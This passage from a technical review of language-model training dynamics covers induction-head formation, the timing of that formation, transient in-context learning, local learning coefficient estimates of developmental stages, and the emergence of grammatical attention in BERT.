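Several second-layer heads contribute to solving the task. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. But the strongest head alone achieved about 98% accuracy, and so did the other heads together without it. Removing heads only one at a time would have made most of them appear to do nothing. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one working second-layer head, every network still learned the task, but later in training than networks with more working heads.

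For the clamping experiments, they kept only the strongest second-layer head, so that a single circuit could form:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The complete previous-token head | Matching and copying | A drop over about 75,000 iterations |
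| Copying of the label | Previous-token head and matching | Brief plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three sub-circuits interact: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. The model learns each one smoothly, or nearly so, when the other two are in place. The jump appears only when at least two have to develop together.

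A toy model gives the reason. Let single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$, so that the circuit works only if all three are present. (Singh and colleagues use vectors, but the principle is the same.) Gradient descent then changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc.$$

If $a$, $b$ and $c$ all start at 0.1, $a$ initially grows at a rate of about 0.01. If $c$ is already at its final value of 1, the rate is about 0.1, and if $b$ and $c$ are both at 1, it is 0.9. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak and faster as they strengthen. The loss therefore plateaus for a long time and then drops rapidly, even though no part changes discontinuously.

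Adding more kinds of character to the data delayed the transition because matching took longer to learn, while copying was unaffected. Adding more labels slowed the learning of copying instead. Earlier accounts had focused on matching and treated copying as easy. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so learning to copy may also delay the transition in them, but nobody has repeated the clamping experiments on natural text.

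### What sets the timing

On natural text, the timing turns out to be quite predictable. Aoyama and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on a billion tokens of web text each, with batches of 4 to 512 texts and contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens. They saved 30 checkpoints per run, fitted straight segments to the curve of the prefix-matching score, and took the first bend as the point of formation. With $B$ for the number of texts per batch and $C$ for their length in tokens, the number of updates before induction heads start to form is approximately

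$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}.$$

Multiplying the number of updates by the $BC$ tokens in each update gives the number of training tokens, $N = e^{13.26}B^{0.63}C^{0.38}$. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Three random seeds gave similar times in each of the six configurations that Aoyama and colleagues repeated. Model size had no significant effect on the timing, although larger Pythia models generally go through the n-gram phases earlier than smaller ones.

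For contexts of 1,024 tokens and batches of 16, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With batches of 512, it predicts only about 780 updates, but 407 million tokens. Induction heads therefore do not appear after a fixed amount of training, and the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to the models in which Olsson and colleagues found it.

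The formula doesn't fit those models very well. The small ones used about a million tokens per update and contexts of 8,192 tokens. With those settings, the formula predicts roughly 370 million tokens, but the observed figure was 1 to 3 billion. Their contexts were longer than any that Aoyama and colleagues tried, and their learning rate was still increasing during the first 1.5 billion tokens. These differences may explain some of the gap. The formula also predicts only when the rise begins.

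How suddenly induction heads form depends partly on the training data. When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages in which a pair of tokens recurs, while holding batch and context size constant, the prefix-matching score rose more steeply but did not start to rise significantly earlier. Induction heads didn't form in contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, where few pairs recur.

They then trained 60 models on artificial text to find out how much repetition is enough for induction heads to form. They varied how often an earlier token A is repeated after "A B" ($P_A$) and how reliably B then follows it again ($P_B$). The fitted boundary, at which the best head would reach a prefix-matching score of one half, is $P_B = 0.156\,P_A^{-0.378}$, so a proportional change in reliability matters more than twice as much as the same change in frequency. If such repeats make up a tenth of the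 tokens, B must follow about 37% of the time, and if they make up a hundredth, about 89%.

Repetition alone was not enough, however. In text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score even when both values were 0.9, though other measures showed partial copying.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) finds no sign that a particular batch of data triggers the transition, even though it comes at a predictable time. The training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly over the run, including the long period before the scores rose. Influential examples from early, middle or late in training all worked better than random ones when substituted into the 100 steps of the transition. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the examples in that window were masked. These results are consistent with a circuit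 that builds up gradually but has a visible effect only late.

### When in-context learning fades

A network that has learned to use its context can later stop doing so. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) trained networks on sequences of examples and labels. The networks could find the answer in the context, but they could also memorize the labels, which stayed the same throughout training. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, when in-context learning was still improving. With much longer training, it peaked and then disappeared, and the networks answered from associations stored in their weights instead. The training loss kept falling throughout, so the decline wasn't visible in the loss curve.

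The second strategy replaces the first gradually. In a simplified version of the task, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies the second strategy as a hybrid that takes the candidate labels from the context but uses the weights to choose between them. Both strategies were active between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, with the balance shifting steadily from the first to the second. Any boundary between an in-context stage and an in-weights stage would fall within this overlap.

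Fading can occur only when the model is able to memorise, as *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) states. Its main experiments don't meet this condition, because about 400 million contexts each have their own assignment of labels, far too many to store, so studying fading requires a separate set-up. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) also finds fading in a one-layer transformer that never forms induction heads.

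Language models probably meet this condition only in part. They can memorise common phrases, but not the names and phrases that are new to a particular document. In the runs of Olsson and colleagues, which repeated no training text, the in-context learning score held steady to the end. The mechanism could still have changed while the score stayed the same, because the loss at the 50th token keeps improving and a constant gap becomes harder to maintain.

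### One transition or several?

Induction heads seem to form in a single event, judging by the model's behaviour. Aoyama and colleagues found that attention to the correct token, the boost to its logit and its rank among the predictions all changed abruptly at about the same time. Only the rate at which it became the top prediction lagged slightly, as expected, because a token can climb thousands of ranks without reaching the top.

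The induction circuit has at least three parts, and they needn't start forming together. The clamping experiments don't settle when each part forms in ordinary training, because they measure how each is learned when the others are supplied. In the task of Singh and colleagues, a previous-token head has no obvious use until the rest of the circuit exists. In language, it can develop first because knowing the previous token also improves predictions from longer n-grams. This seems to happen in the two-layer model of Hoogland and colleagues, where the circuit's preparation and final emergence fall into separate stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the circuit in this model involves two previous-token heads, a head that attends to the current token and two induction heads.

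The circuit also gains and loses heads after the transition. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tested every head in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE at ten checkpoints per model. About two-thirds of the final induction heads already passed the test within the first 2% of training. But many strong early heads later dropped out and others joined, so of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend to the first token regardless of the text, and the circuit no longer depended on them. Others came to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and removing those still damaged induction.

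Early heads can also be the source of later ones. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that become deeper during training by copying their own layers. Ten of the twelve strongest induction heads at the end came from two heads that were already strong before the first copying. Function-vector heads, which other researchers credit with few-shot learning, formed later than induction heads in the same models.

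The abilities of small models do change abruptly, but their internal structure changes gradually both before and after. Models keep following the copying rule after many of the heads that first carried it out have stopped doing so, which makes the "induction stage" easier to define by its function than by a fixed set of heads.

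## What stages does the local learning coefficient reveal?

Researchers could trace the gradual growth of the induction circuit because they already knew which attention patterns to look for. For most of what a language model learns, they don't know what to look for. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a number that researchers can estimate at each checkpoint without knowing which circuits are forming, so it might reveal stages that nobody had thought to test for. It comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different parameter settings can give the same predictions.

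### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

Suppose $w^*$ is a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of the nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most $\varepsilon$ above the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a positive constant, and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity, which equals 1 in the simplest cases.

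If a model has one parameter $w$ and its loss is $w^2$, the values of $w$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC, $\lambda$, is $1/2$. If the loss is $w^4$, the interval has length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. Dividing $\varepsilon$ by 10,000 makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times. The second loss is more degenerate, and its LLC is lower.

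A loss of $100w^2$ gives an interval a tenth as long as $w^2$ does, but both intervals shrink at the same rate, so $\lambda$ is still 1/2. The exact LLC therefore doesn't measure how steep or narrow a valley is.

When the loss is a sum of terms in separate parameters, its LLC is the sum of the terms' LLCs. Hoogland and colleagues give the example of $w_1^2 + w_2^2 + w_3^2$, which has an LLC of 3/2. If the loss doesn't depend on $w_3$, the LLC falls to 1. It is also 1 for $w_1^2 + w_2^4 + w_3^4$, where all three parameters matter but two matter less near the minimum. A model with $d$ parameters and no degeneracy has an LLC of $d/2$, or about 1.5 million for a model with 3 million parameters. The LLC is thus a little like half the number of parameters the model effectively uses.

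Products of parameters also cause degeneracy, and they arise in any deep network because signals pass through several weights in turn. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^2$, it stays at zero when either parameter is zero, whatever the value of the other. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the region with loss below $\varepsilon$ has volume $4\varepsilon^{1/2}\left(1+\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$. So $\lambda$ is 1/2 and $m$ is 2, and the two parameters together have the same LLC as one ordinary parameter.

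An older way to describe a minimum uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its largest eigenvalues describe only the steepest directions, not the degenerate ones. Its rank shows how many directions have no quadratic term, but is the same whether a parameter enters the loss as $w^4$ or has no effect.

### Estimating the LLC from samples

Nobody can compute these volumes directly in millions of dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues use an estimator that Lau and colleagues developed:

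$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right] - \ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the average loss on $n$ samples of data. The expectation is over parameter settings $w$ near $w^*$, which a sampler draws with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right).$$

The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ sets how strongly it is pulled towards $w^*$. In a more degenerate landscape, the sampler finds other low-loss parameter settings more easily, so the estimate is lower.

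The one-parameter examples show why the formula works. Without $\gamma$, a loss of $w^2$ gives a bell curve over $w$ with an average loss of $1/(2n\beta)$, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. For $w^4$, the average loss is $1/(4n\beta)$, so the same multiplication gives 1/4.

The sampling method is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step, the sampler moves the parameters to reduce the loss on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise. Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 independent chains of 200 steps at every checkpoint of the language model, which took about 200 hours in total on one A100 graphics processor. Using the same batches and noise sequence at every checkpoint made the curve smoother without changing its overall shape.

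However, the theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a model in the middle of training is usually not at one. On a slope, the sampler can find parameters with a lower loss than $w^*$ by moving downhill. If the loss is linear with slope $g$, the sampler moves an average distance of $n\beta g/\gamma$ downhill, and the slope contributes $-(n\beta g)^2/\gamma$ to the estimate. With the settings used for the two-layer model, $n\beta \approx 21.7$ and $\gamma = 100$, a slope of 1 lowers the estimate by about 4.7. A change in the slope could therefore look like a change in degeneracy.

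Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that it is surprising that the method works away from minima. They got stable estimates throughout training when the localisation was strong enough, and they cite similar findings by Chen and colleagues for small autoencoders. They suggest that the estimator may be measuring the LLC of some other function that has a critical point at the current parameters, but they leave this as an open problem.

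Strong localisation also has a cost. Suppose the loss along one direction is $\tfrac{1}{2}kw^2$. Its true contribution to the LLC is 1/2 for any positive $k$, but its contribution to the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta k}{n\beta k+\gamma}.$$

With the same settings, a direction with $k = 4.6$ contributes half as much to the estimate as it should, and flatter directions contribute even less. So in practice the estimate depends on curvature, and its absolute value depends on the sampler.

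Three papers from 2026 instead estimate LLCs in small networks: *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, *Dead-Direction Signatures* and *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*.

| Work | Step size | Localisation $\gamma$ | Sampling per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, two-layer model | 0.001 | 100 | 20 chains of 200 steps |
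| *A Basin-Selection Perspective* | 0.0001 | 5 | 3 chains of 700 steps |
| *Dead-Direction Signatures*, modular addition | 0.001 | 300 | 4 chains of 1,100 steps |
| *The Geometric Anatomy* | 0.00001 | 10,000 | 500 steps |

Different models need different settings, which makes LLC values from different papers hard to compare. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* uses the same settings for all its runs and relies only on comparisons between them.

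Choosing the settings can also involve knowing where the transition is. *Dead-Direction Signatures* tested a grid of 25 combinations on checkpoints from before and after grokking, and preferred the one that gave the most consistent estimates at both. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* also checks consistency, and repeated estimates in its smallest model had a coefficient of variation below 5%. Neither test can detect an error that affects every estimate in the same way.

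### Why a learner might move in steps

Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect stages. Its argument concerns a Bayesian learner, which keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings (the posterior) and updates it as data arrive. The posterior probability of a region around a minimum is proportional to $e^{-F_n}$, where the free energy $F_n$ after $n$ samples is approximately

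$$F_n \approx n\,\ell_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n.$$

A low loss or a low LLC makes a region more favorable. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of data points, $n$, while the LLC term grows only in proportion to $\log n$, so accuracy matters more relative to degeneracy as $n$ increases.

For example, suppose that a second region has a loss lower by 0.01 than the first and an LLC higher by 5. The two are equally probable when

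$$0.01\,n = 5\ln n,$$

which happens near $n = 4{,}170$. After 1,000 samples, the second region's advantage in loss is worth 10 and its disadvantage in complexity about 34.5, so the posterior is almost entirely in the first region. After 10,000 samples, the figures are 100 and 46, and almost all of it is in the second. If the smaller terms in the formula are equal, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of the first region at about 3,640 samples to 100 to 1 in favour of the second at about 4,690. The learner's predictions therefore change over a fairly short interval, although both terms in the formula change smoothly.

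Unlike this Bayesian learner, a neural network in training has a single parameter setting, which moves through the landscape in small steps. A posterior can shift to a distant region without passing through anything in between. The $n$ in the formula is also the number of samples, not the number of training steps. If no easy path leads out of a region, a network could stay there long after a Bayesian learner would have left. It could also move through a region too quickly to show a plateau.

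Hoogland and colleagues treat the Bayesian result as an analogy that motivates their method, and say its general relationship to deep learning is not yet understood. Their main evidence for a connection again comes from Chen and colleagues' small autoencoders. In these models, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated LLC changed suddenly at the switches.

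By this analogy, a learner's LLC should stay constant while the learner is near one minimum and change when it moves to another. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models, with brief plateaus between them, so they place their stage boundaries at the plateaus of the LLC curve.

### Five stages in a two-layer language model

The two-layer language model has eight attention heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and its training text came from the Pile, a large public collection. Hoogland and colleagues first located the plateaus in its LLC curve and then looked for changes in behaviour and structure that matched the resulting stages:

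| Stage | Steps | LLC | Main change found |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Rises | Predictions approach bigram statistics |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Rises | Common longer n-grams; use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Falls | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Rises | Induction heads and in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Rises slightly | None identified |

The main evidence for LM1 is that the model closely matches bigram statistics at about step 900. Many of the pairs it learns are parts of the same word, such as "te" and "ll", because the vocabulary is small.

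The evidence that the model learned longer n-grams in LM2 comes from its loss on the last tokens of 1,000 common sequences. To account for general improvement in using context, Hoogland and colleagues divided the model's loss on ordinary text, at the same position, by its loss on these sequences. This ratio rose greatly during LM2 for sequences of three and four tokens. The sequences came from entries in GPT-2's larger vocabulary that the smaller vocabulary splits up, as in "L", "in", "ux", so the test shows mainly that the model was learning to complete words and common fragments of text.

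The model also began to use its positional embedding in LM2. By step 6,400, the vectors for the 1,024 positions lay close to a line, possibly a curved one, with 94.2% of their variance along one direction. If each vector were a random step away from the one before, the figure would be about 61%. This arrangement makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens, which it needs to do to learn n-grams on its own.

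During LM3 and LM4, two first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token. In LM4, two second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model's in-context learning score improves. The model also gets better at completing "Dursley" in the *Harry Potter* passage that Olsson and colleagues used.

These changes aren't confined to single stages. In LM2, some first-layer heads had already started to attend more to the previous token, and the two that end up in the induction circuit continued to do so through LM4. The label "previous-token heads" therefore describes only the most noticeable change in LM3.

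The boundaries around LM3, the shortest stage, are the most certain, provided that the dip in the LLC during that stage isn't noise. The LLC rises before LM3, falls during it and rises again afterwards, so it peaks at step 6,500 and reaches a trough at step 8,500. Its slope has to pass through zero at both steps, whatever tolerance the researchers choose and whether they plot time on a linear or a logarithmic axis. At steps 900 and 17,000, the LLC rises on both sides, so the curve only has to become flat enough to mark a boundary, and a stricter tolerance could remove it. Noise is an unlikely explanation for the dip because all five training seeds produced LM1 to LM4.

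Even so, the exact stage boundaries are uncertain. *Embryology of a Language Model* studies the same model but puts the end of LM3 at step 9,000 and the end of LM4 at step 17,500. Late in training, the estimates become noisier, and Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusions from the possible subdivisions of LM5.

The main result is that changes in the LLC coincide with the other changes. This result would be stronger if Hoogland and colleagues had chosen what to measure from the LLC curve alone. They used the curve to set the stage boundaries, but they chose measures such as the prefix-matching score because earlier work had shown that small transformers learn n-grams and form induction heads. Many quantities change during training, so some will change near almost any set of boundaries. A stricter test would count how many changes coincide with randomly placed boundaries.

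A match in timing also can't show what causes what, even though one version of the paper is titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. New circuits could change the degeneracy, degeneracy could affect which circuits the model can easily form, or a rapid improvement in the loss could change both. One test would be to stop previous-token heads from forming and see whether the LLC still falls after step 6,500.

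*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that researchers have so far mostly matched changes in the LLC to events they already knew about, after training had finished. Nobody has yet shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens. Successful predictions would make the match much harder to dismiss as an artifact of which measures researchers chose.

### When the coefficient falls

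The free-energy argument explains a move to a region with a lower loss and a higher LLC, but in LM3 both fall. A region with a lower loss and a lower LLC would have the lower free energy for every $n$ above 1, so according to the two main terms, a Bayesian learner would prefer it from the start. The formula's smaller terms, one of which reflects how much prior probability a region has, could delay the move, but nobody has shown that they do here. Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that the LLC's fall in LM3 may be related to interactions between heads.

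The second model shows a much clearer fall. It is a transformer with MLP layers and about 50,000 parameters, and it learns linear regression in context. Each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs related by a linear rule with some noise, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. The rule changes with every sequence, so the model can't memorise it.

The LLC curve again gives five stages. In the first, up to step 1,000, the model learns to predict near zero for every input, which is the best guess for a predictor that ignores the context. In the second, between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learns to work out the rule from the earlier pairs. The LLC then falls through the third and fourth stages, which last until step 320,000. In these stages, the model keeps improving on typical sequences but gets worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues found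 no significant change in the last stage. All five seeds produced the same stages.

This fall in the LLC has a partial explanation. Before producing its output, the model rescales each dimension of the residual stream by a trainable weight, and during the third and fourth stages a large fraction of these weights go to zero. The prediction then depends on only a few dimensions. Many parameters that affected only the other dimensions can change without affecting the loss, which is what a lower LLC means. This explains how the LLC can fall, but not why training moves the model in that direction.

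Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the Hessian in the regression model. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries. From about step 20,000, these measures of curvature were falling while the LLC was still rising. However, two of the boundaries were also clearly visible in the loss curve, so the LLC adds a measurement of those two but wasn't needed to find them.

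The LLC can also fall late in training outside supervised learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports LLC estimates for 25 small models trained by reinforcement learning. Their training had three phases, with mean LLCs of 28, 126 and 329, and the estimates declined gradually in the second half of the last phase. The proposed explanation is that the models were moving towards simpler representations around the same minimum. The large increases between phases fit the free-energy picture well. However, the runs used the task settings that had produced two transitions most often, so they can't show how common such phases are.

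### Following single heads

A single number for the whole model can't show which part of it is changing. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, addressed this by refining the LLC in two ways. They could let only the weights of one head vary while holding the rest of the model fixed, and they could measure the loss on a chosen kind of text. The refined coefficient is

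$$\lambda = -\lim_{t\to 0^+}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)},$$

with the volume $V$ now taken over the chosen weights and the chosen data. It is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the permitted loss is cut in half. If $V$ is proportional to $t^{1/2}$, halving $t$ divides the volume by $\sqrt{2}$, which costs half a bit.

In the same two-layer model, the curves for different heads start out similar and then diverge. Wang and colleagues grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, without giving it any information about what the heads do. The groups matched the types they had identified by other means: previous-token heads, a current-token head, induction heads, and multigram heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, possibly with other tokens in between, and multigram heads are those whose removal most harms the prediction of such sequences.

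In the second layer, the heads with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more multigrams, while those with lower coefficients followed simple rules, such as induction or matching brackets. This makes sense if the coefficient measures how much information a head's weights contain, since storing many multigrams takes more information than storing a simple rule.

Code often repeats the same names and syntax, so Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher coefficients on code than on ordinary text, and multigram heads to have lower ones. Both expectations were correct. At the end of training, the two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code, which suggested that it specialised in patterns common there. The researchers then removed each head and looked at which predictions worsened most. For the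 head with the higher coefficient on code, these involved more punctuation and special characters.

This is better evidence than the match between stages and events, because the coefficient suggested a difference between two heads that a separate experiment then confirmed. However, the experiment tests what the heads do at the end of training, not the stage boundaries.

The refined coefficients offer a possible explanation of LM3. Wang and colleagues describe the two-layer model as behaving first like a model with no attention layers, which is limited to bigrams, and then like a one-layer model. It starts to differ from a one-layer model around LM3.

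To see what changes at that point, they trained a one-layer transformer and measured the refined coefficient on data it generated. A head's coefficient on these data reflects how much information the head contains about patterns simple enough for a one-layer model to learn. Early in training, it was similar to the head's coefficient on real text. The two began to differ around LM3, which they interpret as a loss of information about simple multigrams relative to the other information in the head.

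During LM3, the coefficient on the one-layer data fell for multigram heads in the first layer and rose for heads in the second layer. Wang and colleagues think this means the first-layer heads were shifting from simple multigrams to more complex ones computed together with the second layer. If they are right, the model develops previous-token heads in LM3 and also reorganises what it had already learned. This reorganisation might be related to the fall in the overall LLC, but a fall in some heads' coefficients can't explain the overall fall, because the coefficients of single heads don't simply add up to the coefficient of the whole model.

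Wang and colleagues can't guarantee that any single estimate of the local learning coefficient in a transformer is accurate, because nobody knows the true value, but they expect the estimates to rank the attention heads correctly.

### Which tokens respond to which heads

A further step is to measure the effect of each head on each individual prediction. *Embryology of a Language Model* uses a quantity called susceptibility. For a head $C$, a context $x$ and the next token $y$, it is

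$$\chi^{C}_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\left[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\right],$$

where $\phi_C$ is the increase in the overall loss when only the weights of head $C$ change, $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on this one prediction, and $L$ is the overall loss. As with the LLC, the covariance is over random changes to the parameters, with those that damage the overall loss being less likely.

If changes to a head that raise the overall loss tend to harm this prediction even more, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict $y$. If those changes tend to improve the prediction relative to others, the susceptibility is positive, and the head probably makes $y$ harder to predict. A head's susceptibilities across many tokens form a function of the input, much like Xu's functional modes, except that the parameters move randomly rather than along recent updates.

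Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head, which can serve as its coordinates in a 16-dimensional space. At step 900, the end of LM1, a single direction accounted for 98.81% of the variation among tokens. Along this direction, tokens differ mainly in their average susceptibility across all heads, so the heads had hardly begun to respond differently from one another. By the end of training, this direction's share of the variation had fallen to 95.19%, and the share of all other directions had grown from 1.19% to 4.81%.

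This small remainder contains most of the visible structure. The UMAP method also plots the points in two or three dimensions, keeping neighbours together where possible. At step 900, different kinds of token are mostly mixed together. By the end of training, word beginnings, word endings, numbers, brackets and repeated sequences occupy different regions. The repeated sequences separate from the rest as the induction circuit forms.

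The plots also show that spaces, line breaks and similar tokens form a group that sticks out from the main body of points, which earlier work on this model had missed. The proposed explanation is that the model has learned to count these tokens. The overall arrangement was similar in four models trained with different seeds.

The average susceptibilities for each kind of token changed rapidly between steps 900 and 9,000. This supports the boundary at the end of LM1, since little separation is visible before that point. But the rapid change covers both LM2 and LM3, so it doesn't by itself confirm a boundary at step 6,500. The UMAP plots can't date the boundaries, because they show four checkpoints chosen at the ends of stages already identified using the LLC. UMAP can also distort distances between groups, so the numerical averages are safer evidence.

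### Moving to larger models

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies susceptibilities to the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, which is more than four times as large as the two-layer model and has MLP layers. From 780,000 tokens in context, it identifies groups for hundreds of patterns, including the beginnings of sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax, and reports that this structure persists across model sizes. This is evidence that the method still finds interpretable patterns in a more standard language model, but showing that the larger model acquires them in the same five stages would require following both the patterns and the LLC through training.

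*The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* includes models with up to 85 million parameters, but these learn algorithmic tasks, where the researcher decides which rules exist and can test for each one. Natural language has far more patterns that occur at very different frequencies, so the LLC of a large language model might rise steadily as many small changes overlap. Hoogland and colleagues expect only major changes, such as the development of in-context learning, to be large enough to appear between plateaus.

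The compute needed for sampling is a practical limit but probably not a prohibitive one. Hoogland and colleagues found that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, repeating their main analysis on a billion-parameter model would take about 67,000 GPU hours. When they repeated the analysis on other seeds with fewer chains, each run took only about 2 hours on a TPU (a Google processor for machine learning), which scales to roughly 670 hours for a billion-parameter model. The sampler would also need new settings for each model, and settings that work at the end of training can give divergent estimates at earlier checkpoints.

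## Do later stages appear, and do larger models show them?

N-grams and copying leave out much of the structure of text, especially grammar, so researchers have mainly looked for later stages in how models learn grammar. Their clearest evidence of a sudden change comes from a model that fills in hidden words. In models with around a billion parameters or more, they have found rapid early changes in the geometry of weights and internal states, but it is less clear what the models are learning during these changes.

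### Attention that follows grammar

A masked language model predicts hidden tokens in a text from the words on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT-Base, a 12-layer masked language model, on books and English Wikipedia with three random seeds, and analysed the first 300,000 training steps.

In a dependency parse, almost every word links to a parent, the word it depends on. In "birds build ugly nests", "ugly" depends on "nests", and "nests" on "build". Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in one such relation, for example between adjectives and their nouns. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they let each head $h$ guess which word is linked to word $i$, by taking the word with the most attention in either direction:

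$$f_h(i) = \arg\max_j\,\max\left(\alpha^h_{ij},\,\alpha^h_{ji}\right).$$

The unlabeled attachment score is the share of links that the attention heads guess correctly, counting only the best head for each type of relation.

In all three runs, this score rose almost entirely within one brief window, which the researchers call the structure onset. The loss began to fall steeply at about the same time and kept falling for 20,000 to 30,000 steps, or 7% to 10% of the period they analysed. The attachment score levelled off partway through this drop. The model then started to improve quickly on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which it must score the grammatical sentence higher. Two changes therefore happened during a single drop in the loss, first in the model's attention and then in its grammatical ability.

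Chen and colleagues dated both changes by finding the step at which a curve $f$ bends upwards most:

$$\arg\max_t\;\left(f(t-\Delta)+f(t+\Delta)-2f(t)\right).$$

Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the formula gives a time for the change but doesn't show that it was sudden. The evidence that it was sudden is how steep the curves are around that time.

### Suppressing and promoting the structure

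To test whether the model needs this structure, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j).$$

Here $L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden tokens, the sum is over syntactically linked words, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the strongest attention that any head gives to the link. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

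| Treatment | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which researchers test a model after some further training.

With the structure suppressed throughout, neither onset clearly appeared, and grammatical accuracy ended lower. This supports the claim that the grammatical improvement depends on the attention structure. But the fall of 0.07 is only about twice its standard error. The model also still learned a good deal of grammar, given that guessing would score 0.5, and Chen and colleagues accept that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. Linked words often stand close together, so suppression also pushes the model to ignore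 how near words are to the one it is predicting, as the researchers note. This could account for part of the fall in accuracy.

Promoting the structure lowered the loss early in training but left it much higher by step 100,000, and it did not improve grammar. Ordinary runs with higher attachment scores were not more capable either.

The timing of the suppression also mattered. Under suppression, an earlier drop in the loss began at around step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Lifting the penalty at step 3,000, before this drop, produced a slightly better model than the one trained without suppression, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Brief suppression also made the attention structure form sooner and more strongly, but after prolonged suppression the sharp rise did not occur. Lifting the penalty during the drop produced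 the worst models.

These experiments nearly meet the intervention criterion, because interfering with one change altered a later one in the predicted direction. However, they tested a model that predicts each missing word from the words on both sides, and models that use only the preceding words may learn grammar differently.

### Verb classes before single verbs

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked for stages of grammar learning in GPT-2 small, a left-to-right model. They used 450 checkpoints from a 400,000-step run and confirmed the results with two more seeds. Following research on children, they asked whether a learner first picks up how a whole class of words behaves, or first stores facts about single words and generalises later.

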